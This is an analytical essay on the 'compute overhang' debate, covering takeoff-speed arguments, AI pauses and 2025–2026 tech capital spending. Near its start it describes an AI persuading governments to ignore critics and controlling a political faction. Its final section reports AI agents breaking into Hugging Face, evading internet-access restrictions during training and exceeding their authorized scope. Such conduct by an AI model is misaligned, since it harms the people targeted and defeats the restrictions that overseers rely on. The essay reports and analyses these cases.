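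Some people thought the evidence so far had little to do with the original dispute. One said that fast takeoff had always been about what happens once AI can do AI research and improve itself. This person was willing to bet at 2 to 1 against Christiano's prediction that the economy would double over four years before it doubled in one. Someone else found it hard to imagine a sudden change when AI went from doing 99.99 percent of a researcher's work to doing all of it, and guessed that the share was already closer to 20 percent than 1 percent.

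Much of the disagreement comes from treating Christiano's view as a single prediction. Revenue of $108 billion is large enough for investors to notice, so it supports the value premise if language models are the right technology. But it is far too small a share of world output to show whether takeoff will be slow. An abrupt takeoff in 2030 would refute Christiano's prediction about growth, but investors would still have had years of large AI revenue to respond to.

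### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had argued in 2020 that GDP is the wrong measure and that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. New AI capabilities would cause both this loss and faster GDP growth, but the capabilities responsible and the delays before each effect might differ. Anyone who uses GDP as a guide has to explain why the two should come at about the same time.

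He thought the point of no return could easily come before AI sped up the world economy. That speedup requires products to be designed and tested, factories to be built, and AI to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Long before then, a single system that costs $1 million a day could effectively control a political faction. An AI might not need to seize power if it could persuade governments to keep ignoring the few people who were worried about it.

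Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but by his figures world growth had barely begun to change. A commenter replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Even at the lower rate, a population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, whereas standard estimates of world growth over that period are around 50-fold. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. He still thought GDP could lag behind the events that mattered, and considered the share prices of AI companies a significantly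 better measure, though not a great one.

He wanted to define slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning, whether people are alarmed, and whether several projects are at a similar level. Two of his scenarios show how far these conditions can diverge from GDP. They also show that the investment argument is distinct from Christiano's definition.

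In one scenario, weaker AI is extremely profitable and everyone can see it advancing, but new products take years to spread. Economic growth then jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, without a period of 30 percent growth in between. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, but investors have had plenty of time to raise spending, so there may be no late overhang.

In the other scenario, a government partners with a leading technology company, takes over the country's major computing centers and scales up existing designs until it has a human-level AGI. The system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it changes the economy gradually. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though it began with a sudden jump in one project's computing power.

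## 2023 to 2025: The argument as a reason to scale early

Christiano's argument only predicts what investors will do. In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used similar reasoning to suggest that AGI would be safer if it arrived soon. In his essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued that people and institutions adjust better to a gradual transition than to a sudden one. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman*, a LessWrong post about the essay, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier, and they also seemed to make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

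Altman seems to have meant mainly hardware, which gets cheaper and more plentiful the longer AGI takes. One reader of the LessWrong post was puzzled by this, because developers in 2023 could still use far more computing power than they did. If AGI came very soon, before they had scaled up, the overhang would be large. Another reader took Altman to be comparing an early AGI with one built after a ten-year halt, when a small cluster or even a laptop might provide enough computing power.

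The first reader accepted that logic but pointed out that a ten-year wait could mean that developers need ten years of continuous work, or that they stop for ten years and then build AGI almost at once. Altman's argument is much stronger in the second case, since developers who keep working can use new hardware as it appears.

### The chip plan of 2024

A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about. If human-level AI needs nearly as much computing power as anyone can supply, a chip shortage limits how fast it can improve, and more chips loosen that limit. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise $7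 trillion, but even 1 percent of that would nearly double yearly spending on chipmaking equipment.

Some LessWrong readers defended the plan. One, who worked on AI chips, imagined investors ignoring AI for another 20 years while computing became 256 times cheaper. Chips worth $7 trillion would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody would eventually use them to train a powerful system with almost no warning. The reader argued that if developers instead use every new chip immediately, they can learn from each increase in scale. This reader also expected investors to spend the trillions anyway once AGI existed, so Altman would only be starting the work early.

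The same reader conceded that more chips would make takeoff somewhat faster, but not abrupt. If the hardware to match one worker cost $500,000, an industry that spent $900 billion a year on AI chips would add the equivalent of 1.8 million workers a year.

An opponent replied that speeding up everything cannot make takeoff slower. If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, extremely powerful AGI would exist the next day. On this view, anyone who wants a slow takeoff should speed up everything except the scarcest input. Many people who expect AGI to come from current methods think that input is chips.

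Owners of chips already in use can switch them to a new system, so those chips count toward an overhang, though the defense also assumes they don't. The size of the overhang depends on how many chips exist for each one the largest project uses. If that project uses 100,000 chips out of 10 million, it could grow a hundredfold. Doubling the world's stock reduces this factor only if the project more than doubles its own use. New factories could still help if they let developers learn from larger systems sooner, but they don't shrink the overhang by themselves.

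### How much deliberate acceleration the forecast supports

If investors respond to AI's value early and on a large scale, spending will approach its ceiling without special effort from OpenAI, so the company has little reason to hurry to prevent an overhang. If OpenAI does have to hurry because investors would otherwise leave a large overhang, the capital premise is weaker than Christiano claimed. Altman could answer that he is part of the investor response, since the premise describes the combined decisions of people like him. But then the prospect of profit already explains those decisions, and the safety argument adds little.

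The years after GPT-3 suggest a middle case, in which investors respond but take years to do so. Deliberately scaling faster can then reduce the headroom left when transformative AI arrives. Suppose headroom is 1,000 today, the ceiling stays fixed, and transformative AI needs 4,096 times today's effective compute. Each year, spending doubles, and cheaper chips and better algorithms double what each dollar achieves. The table compares this case with one where developers quadruple spending at the start and then resume doubling it every year.

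| | Ordinary growth | Fourfold increase at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Years until transformative AI | 6 | 5 |
| Total growth in spending | 64-fold | 128-fold |
| Spending headroom at arrival | about 16 | about 8 |
| Growth in what a dollar achieves | 64-fold | 32-fold |

The early increase halves the headroom, but it leaves developers with another factor of two to gain from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and it gives everyone else a year less to prepare. This tradeoff could still be worthwhile if spending can grow faster than technology improves, because a company can rent existing machines in weeks, while new chip factories take years to build. It is a bad tradeoff if AI can improve its own algorithms quickly.

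### A model in which early spending backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a LessWrong post, works through this trade in more detail by adding up the orders of magnitude that developers have gained from higher spending, cheaper hardware and better software. In the model, an explosive phase begins when the total reaches a fixed level, so the more developers have gained from spending by then, the less they have gained from hardware and software. The software gains that remain unused matter most because they are the largest and AI can exploit them fastest.

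The effect of early spending depends on whether investors would have reached their limit before the explosive phase begins. On long timelines they would, so spending early, as Altman advises, gives researchers more time with capable models but doesn't change the maximum speed of takeoff. Christiano predicts this case. On short timelines, spending is still below its limit when the explosive phase begins, and spending more beforehand makes that phase faster.

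In the model, the maximum speed rises by about 10 percent when developers use up the available spending three times as fast before takeoff. The speed more than doubles when the model also accounts for a larger training computer being able to run more AI researchers as soon as training ends, so almost all of the increase depends on how much those extra copies contribute. The author had originally expected early investment to soften takeoff. The author also chose several of the model's values arbitrarily and warned that the model could be wrong in important ways.

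A commenter objected that the model treats the overhang in spending as a fixed amount, although it doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on producing AI chips. In this view, the overhang depends on the share of those chips that the largest training run uses. If a run uses 1 percent of them and doesn't grow for four years while the stock of chips doubles every two, its share falls to a quarter of 1 percent. The room for expansion grows from a hundredfold to four hundredfold, so delay enlarges the overhang. The author found the point interesting and said they would see whether they could easily correct the model.

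This gives developers a reason to use existing chips sooner. But it counts against financing extra chip factories, because growth in chip production enlarges the overhang. It also depends on chip production continuing to grow while the largest project waits, which is much less certain if the whole industry has to wait.

### Technologies that resumed after a pause

In 2023, Heninger looked for evidence of overhangs in other technologies. He examined several hundred graphs, mostly from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. He wanted cases where an outside cause paused a steady trend, and the technology then grew rapidly back to the trend because its inputs had kept improving.

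The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. Drivers set a new record in 1947 but made little further progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Record speeds then rose rapidly for two years but stalled again without quite reaching the old trend.

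Heninger noted that even the most expensive record-breaking cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars, and that someone might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more. This applies the investment argument to cars, where an overhang could build up because hardly anyone stood to profit from using it.

His other cases fit less well:

| Case | What happened | Why Heninger didn't count it |
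|---|---|---|
| Optical cables | a pause, then a full return to the trend | the next design needed three changes at once, so the delay was technical |
| Particle accelerators | alternating slow and fast growth | old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them |
| Alcohol under Prohibition | Americans drank less afterwards than before | no sign of a sudden fall in costs, though he found no usable cost data |
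| Nuclear power | costs fell in the 1960s, then rose as safety rules tightened | supporters of deregulation expect costs to fall tenfold, while the old trend implies a millionfold |

Heninger concluded that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. He suggested several reasons. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened with recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. A ban also discourages investors and drives away skilled workers, who return more slowly than investment. And AI companies buy so many advanced chips that a pause would slow progress in chips too.

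One reader thought all of Heninger's cases looked like good examples of overhangs. Heninger replied that they resemble overhangs but differ in important ways, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs with no resemblance at all. Another reader argued that nuclear power has a "design overhang", because engineers have developed better reactors that hardly anyone builds. This reader expected slow growth after deregulation while the industry rebuilt itself, then faster growth.

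The most detailed counterexample was the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars. Aircraft kept improving in the meantime, and by one reader's weighted count, the United States then expanded its carrier fleet about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found the available data on fleet sizes too unreliable to use, and thought that navies grow mainly in response to the international situation. Another commenter agreed that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, with or without an earlier treaty.

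The study is good evidence against assuming a rebound by default. But only a few of its cases involve a pause with an outside cause, and the clearest of these did produce some catch-up growth. None of them involves an input as general as computing power, which has many buyers outside AI.

### What a pause would leave in place

AI Impacts had argued earlier in 2023 that a limit on training compute causes rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if developers can then catch up with where they would have been. Full catch-up is unlikely because a paused developer misses out on practice and on the money, skilled staff and research help that new systems bring. A government could also raise the limit gradually.

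*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post written in August 2023, similarly argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, research and supporting infrastructure, so all of them would advance less than they otherwise would. Even if progress rebounded after the pause, safety researchers wouldn't necessarily have less time with advanced systems. If the last stages before superintelligence would have taken two years without a pause, researchers would be worse off only if the rebound got through those stages in much less than two years.

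A commenter replied by estimating the effect of a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would give a 64-fold improvement. Algorithms would improve by at least the same factor, and companies would be willing to spend eight times more, for a total increase of about 32,000-fold. The hardware figure is far too high if Epoch AI is right that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every three years. Replacing 64 with 2 reduces the total to about 1,000, and if algorithms improve only as much as hardware, the total is 32.

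Much of the disagreement is about what the pause would cover. The post's author expected chipmakers to cut their plans if their largest customers bought less. The commenter replied that people would still buy chips for games and for running existing models. Another reader thought a pause on only the largest training runs would leave 90 percent of the overhang problem in place, because hardware and algorithms would improve almost as fast as before.

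Under such a limited pause, the capital premise implies a worse overhang. If existing models are profitable, investors keep funding data centers while the rules limit the largest training run, so developers can scale it up much further when the rules end. A broad pause that makes investors lose interest in AI would leave much less unused computing power.

### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answered the case for racing ahead in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, published on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might still be smart enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs, and that a thousand smarter and faster AIs could soon follow. They note that a data center uses as much electricity as a small city,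 while a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb.

The electricity comparison suggests that AI could become far more efficient, but not that it would do so quickly. Still, using every available chip cannot remove an overhang in algorithms, and if AGI arrives early, more algorithmic improvements may remain to be found. Yudkowsky and Soares can make this point without denying Christiano's forecast about investors.

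They also point out, as devrandom had in 2024, that the hardware used to train an AI can then run many copies of it. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 trained on about 10,000 chips and could run on about eight, so the training hardware could run more than 1,000 copies. The reader also reckoned that a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the larger training computer could run three times as many copies.

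Yudkowsky and Soares's broadest objection is that rapid, gradual improvement wouldn't teach anyone to make AI safe. Developers grow AI systems rather than designing them in detail, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems reliably care about what their makers intend. They call the idea that building AI sooner would solve this "practically a non sequitur". Altman partly answers this in his essay, where he writes that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that remains true, an extra year with nearly dangerous systems could help safety research more than several years without them. Yudkowsky and Soares think much of the work has to happen in sequence. If so, starting the final stage earlier loses time that a slower takeoff may not make up for.

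Finally, they say Altman's rush to build more computing hardware showed that his "excuse" for racing was hollow. This is some evidence about his motives, but not about whether the argument is sound. Their description of the essay as an excuse to go as fast as possible also omits his statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models.

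## 2025 and 2026: Current spending and the size of jump it still allows

OpenAI was far from alone in its rush to build computing hardware. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta put about $410 billion into capital expenditure in 2025, which is what firms spend on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. After their first-quarter results they planned about $725 billion for 2026. Both figures come from a Financial Times count in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists how the companies changed their plans over the year:

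| Company | January forecast for 2026 | July forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | more than $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

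In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, up 84 percent from a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its forecast because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

### Growth compared with a tenfold jump

By Fitzgerald's count, the third-quarter total is 84 percent of what the companies spent in all of 2024, so they spent about $250 billion that year. Their spending therefore grew about 1.6-fold in 2025 and will grow about 1.8-fold in 2026 if they keep to their plans. At the 2026 rate, a tenfold increase takes four years.

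Christiano said it would count against him if one year's spending were ten times all previous spending, and this has not happened. The four companies' cumulative capital expenditure passed $2 trillion in 2026, so they had spent about $1.5 trillion before the year began. Their spending for 2026 is about half of that earlier total, and a tenfold jump would have required $15 trillion.

Only part of this money goes to AI. In the third quarter, $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion went to its cloud unit, which also does a lot of non-AI computing. If AI's share of capital expenditure is rising, AI spending is growing faster than the total. But even if that share had doubled in one year, AI spending would have grown only 3.6-fold.

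Forecasters expect slower growth in 2027. The estimates below come from Fitzgerald, from the credit rating agency Moody's in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), from the bank Goldman Sachs in الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), and from the research firm TrendForce in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

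| Forecaster | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | the four above | $720–740 billion | $1 trillion | 35–39 percent |
| Moody's | the four, Oracle and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion | about 25 percent |
| Goldman Sachs | five largest US cloud companies | not given | $1.2 trillion | over 50 percent |
| TrendForce | nine, including four Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | 60 percent |

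### How much room is left

How much further spending can grow depends heavily on whether one counts total AI investment, one laboratory's stock of compute, or a single training run.

Total AI investment in a year cannot exceed world output, which the International Monetary Fund projected at $123.6 trillion for 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. The practical limit is far lower because people also need food and housing.

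The best public estimate of a single laboratory's compute is from 2025, when Epoch AI thought OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would be worth about $40 billion by the end of 2026. The ceiling in the table is a trillion-dollar cluster, which is more than the four companies' combined capital expenditure for the year.

The largest training run by 2025 cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion, and three ceilings seem relevant:

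- **The developer's own chips.** Epoch AI thought laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. Since the stock itself grows 2.2-fold a year, the larger share accounts for a factor of about 2.3 after one year and 5 after two.
- **Every server the four companies buy in 2026.** Alphabet spends about 65 percent of its infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. If the others do the same, the four will buy about $475 billion worth this year, and using all of it for six months would cost about $40 billion.
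- **A national project.** One percent of US output, the ceiling that Carey used in 2018, is now $318 billion.

| Quantity | Current level | Ceiling | Spending headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI investment | $730 billion a year | $123.6 trillion | 170 |
| One laboratory's stock of compute | $40 billion | $1 trillion | 25 |
| One training run, developer's own chips | $0.5–1 billion | $1–5 billion | 2 to 5 |
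| One training run, all servers the four companies buy in 2026 | $0.5–1 billion | $40 billion | 40 to 80 |
| One training run, national project | $0.5–1 billion | $318 billion | 320 to 640 |

These figures are rough. Many of the servers in the fourth row are ordinary machines that would be of little use for training. The largest runs of 2026 have probably cost more than those of 2025, which would reduce the headroom in the last three rows.

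A thousandfold increase in total AI investment would cost $730 trillion a year, about six times world output. The same increase in one laboratory's compute spending would cost $40 trillion, a third of world output. A thousandfold increase in spending on one training run would cost $500 billion to $1 trillion, in the range of what the four companies are spending this year. The jump is therefore impossible for the industry and close to impossible for a laboratory, but for a single run it would cost only two or three times what a government might pay.

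Christiano's original argument was about a single training run. In the passage that he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, $X is the money raised "to train an AGI". A developer that owns no chips would have to buy them with that money, so $X might be closer to the value of the chips a laboratory owns. It is certainly not the investment of the whole industry. Anyone who cites the industry's $730 billion to show that a late jump is impossible is using a different quantity from Christiano's, and the one for which impossibility is easiest to show.

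Even so, the room to increase spending on a single run has shrunk a great deal. By Carey's figures, the US government could have increased spending 20,000-fold in 2018, and the same ceiling of 1 percent now allows a 320- to 640-fold increase. The room for companies has shrunk less because they can afford much more than they could then. Carey set the ceiling for a private company at $20 billion, based on research budgets, and Amazon alone now spends $220 billion a year on capital projects. With Amazon's spending as the ceiling, the possible increase for a company has fallen from 2,000-fold to between 220- and 440-fold.

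How fast a developer could use this room depends on where the chips come from. It could move its own chips to a new run within weeks. To get the other companies' servers, it would have to outbid their customers or have a government take over the servers. A national project would need new data centers and chips. Epoch AI estimated that such a project could carry out a run 500 times larger than any before, and assumed that the project would take until the end of 2027.

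### Revenue or the hope of it

Investors became much more interested in language models after ChatGPT took off in 2022, and they invested before AI had paid for itself. The four companies' capital expenditure in 2026 is almost seven times the roughly $108 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Goldman Sachs estimated that the five largest US cloud companies would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the coming years to break even.

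Some of the returns have already arrived. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103 percent from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Microsoft's cloud service grew 48 percent. Amazon's grew 37 percent, its fastest pace in 18 quarters, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

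But part of the cloud companies' revenue comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money. Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI and Meta, has $664 billion in contracted future revenue, but it will collect all of it only if its customers can keep paying. Chipmakers also help finance their own customers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have shown interest in buying up to $5 billion of new Meta shares, according to KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026). Cloud companies may cite their growing revenue as a reason to build more, but the part that developers pay with investors' money is weak evidence of what the final customers want.

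Meta has no public cloud business, so it depends more on future products. It says AI is already making its services more engaging and its advertising more effective. Its AI agent, Muse, is expensive to run, but Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and profitable once its revenue has grown. Amazon believes its cloud unit could have revenue of $1 trillion within five to ten years.

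Investment has therefore mostly followed expected revenue, with enough real revenue to make the expectations believable. This helps the investment argument in one way, because investors who act on expectations can start closing the gap earlier and might close it even if profits come late. If they had to see large profits first, AI would need to be profitable for years before it became transformative.

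The capital premise is also more fragile because expectations can collapse much faster than revenue from satisfied customers. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52 percent of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16 percent wanted companies in general to invest more. The companies that buy AI were more confident. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies between May and July, before AI stocks fell, and none of them planned to cut their AI budget.

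Until recently, the executives of the four companies didn't need the fund managers' approval, because they could pay for data centers with profits from advertising, software and online shopping. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations generated $144 billion more than they spent on property and equipment. In the same months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion of the $498 billion their operations generated, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same period of 2025.

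They are now turning to outside investors. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion in bonds in those nine months, and Meta plans to sell up to $95 billion in new shares. The spending of 2025 and 2026 is thus better evidence about a few executives with very profitable businesses than about investors in general. The capital premise will be tested harder from 2027 on, when the companies will need money from investors, many of whom think they are already spending too much.

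A sharp cut in spending would restore some of the headroom. If the four companies halved their spending and could still afford as much as before, headroom for total investment would double. Some of the chips they had already bought would probably become cheap to rent, so a developer that found a better method during the slump could scale it up quickly.

### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of compute would probably slow down soon, even if investors remained willing to pay for it. Its main reason was lead time, which runs from planning a new model to deploying it. Each larger amount of compute requires a kind of construction that takes longer:

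| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | building a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | substantially upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
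| $300 billion | building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concluded that lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, and anyone who pays for a thousandfold increase at once could lose everything on a single bad guess. Epoch AI therefore expected investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to continue. Altman's plan to raise $7 trillion had met with disbelief from investors and chipmakers. As lead times grow, investors wait longer for the results of each round, so spending grows more slowly. On OpenAI's existing trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, and Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moved it to about 2035.

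This supports the spending conclusion well, and it doesn't depend on investors being farsighted. Suppose they ignore the right technology until a year before it becomes transformative, then offer its developers $1 trillion. The developers can't turn most of that money into new chips within the year, because chipmakers have to build the factories first. Lead times do much less to prevent a jump that uses existing chips, which is why Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing quickly for a year or two after growth in a laboratory's total compute had slowed.

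Developers can shorten the delays by applying for permits before they have the money. Construction can also go faster: the AI company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. A government could spend heavily to speed up projects further. Epoch AI said the effect might be half as large as it had estimated, but was confident about its direction.

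Spending by the four largest companies grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, so it does not yet show the slowdown that Epoch AI forecast. This is an imperfect test of the forecast, which was about the compute of individual laboratories. Some of the extra spending also went to higher prices. Meta cited rising component costs as a reason for one of its increases in 2026, so its spending on compute may have grown faster than the compute itself.

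The physical limits that Epoch AI described are easier to see. According to Key4biz, manufacturers have already sold nearly all the memory they can make for AI systems in 2027 and 2028. Connecting a data center to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* (2026) reports that Moody's expects growth to slow in 2027, partly because investors are paying more attention to returns.

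The evidence that investors proceed in steps is mixed. The four companies revise their forecasts every few months, and their spending has never come close to growing tenfold in a year. But long lead times force them to sign contracts well before they know the results. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, nearly two years of its revenue, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Meta has committed about $825 billion. Moody's puts such commitments at $2.8 trillion for the four companies and Oracle together. The companies have in effect agreed to several steps at once, which will make it harder for them to stop if the first step disappoints. It will also be harder for a slump in AI stocks to lower spending quickly and restore room for a large jump.

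### Better algorithms and larger budgets

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek attracted attention for training its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Many commentators concluded that AI companies would now need fewer chips. Epoch AI argued instead that better algorithms would probably lead companies to spend more on compute.

Some people had defended that conclusion with the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource after learning to use it more efficiently. Epoch AI thought this was a poor argument because the effect varies so much between markets. More efficient irrigation has often increased total water use, for example, while more efficient cars have mostly saved fuel.

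What matters is how readily AI can replace other things that people pay for. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the simplest model:

spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1 − σ)

Suppose better algorithms cut the price of AI by two-thirds. If σ is 2, AI replaces other things easily, and spending on it triples relative to everything else. If σ is 0.5, people buy more AI, but not enough to offset the lower price, and relative spending falls by about 42 percent.

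Epoch AI thought the data pointed to a high elasticity. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance in the main phase of training had been falling about threefold a year, yet spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold over the deep learning era. It argued that better algorithms make a large training run more rewarding, because the same budget produces a better model, and also make AI cheap enough to replace other inputs, including human labor. The data show that efficiency gains don't have to reduce spending, but they are weaker evidence that the gains caused the increase. Companies may have spent more because AI looked promising, and might have done so even if algorithms had improved more slowly.

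Spending could also stop rising once everyone has the AI they want. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of US output in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this if it can do most human work. Businesses would then have reason to spend about as much on compute as they now spend on wages, which are about 60 percent of US output. Spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6 percent of output at the time, so this would be a hundredfold increase.

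The hundredfold increase becomes worthwhile only when AI can replace workers, which is a problem for the investment argument because the ceiling on spending then rises just as the decisive systems appear. A breakthrough in algorithms at that point would increase what each chip can do and give investors a reason to buy many more. Lead times would spread those purchases over years, but a developer could use the better algorithm on its existing chips immediately. If the algorithm were ten times as efficient and the developer reassigned enough of its chips to make its training run five times larger, effective compute would rise fiftyfold before any new chips arrived.

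### Chips that developers held back

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training although they had the money and chips to continue. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

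OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. It stopped that run and announced a pause in all other tool-use training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

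Investors did not cause these pauses and could not have prevented them by offering more money. Construction continued, and the four large companies set a spending record in the same quarter, so new hardware kept arriving while some of the most advanced training was paused. The investment argument assumes that a developer with enough chips and a profitable use for them will go ahead, but in this case two developers chose not to.

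A short pause creates only a small overhang. If each year a laboratory's compute grows 2.2-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 6.6-fold. At that rate, effective compute grows by about 8 percent in two weeks and 60 percent in three months. These figures assume that chip purchases and research continue as usual, which becomes less likely the longer a pause lasts. OpenAI could use the idle chips to serve customers with older models, but it could move them back just as easily.

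If developers release less of what they build, AI revenue will understate what AI can do, because customers can't pay for models they can't use. Investors who rely on revenue will then respond later than the value premise suggests. For example, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

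Timing may be the most serious problem for the argument. Developers are most likely to stop when their systems become dangerous, and systems close to transformative AI are likely to be the most dangerous. The longest pauses could therefore come late, when an overhang matters most. Competition limits this as long as rivals keep training, because investors can move their money to them. If all the leading developers paused together for a year, they would keep accumulating chips, and the first to resume could combine a year's growth in hardware with a larger share of its chips for training. On the figures above, its next run could be 4 to 11 times as large as its last, even without better algorithms.
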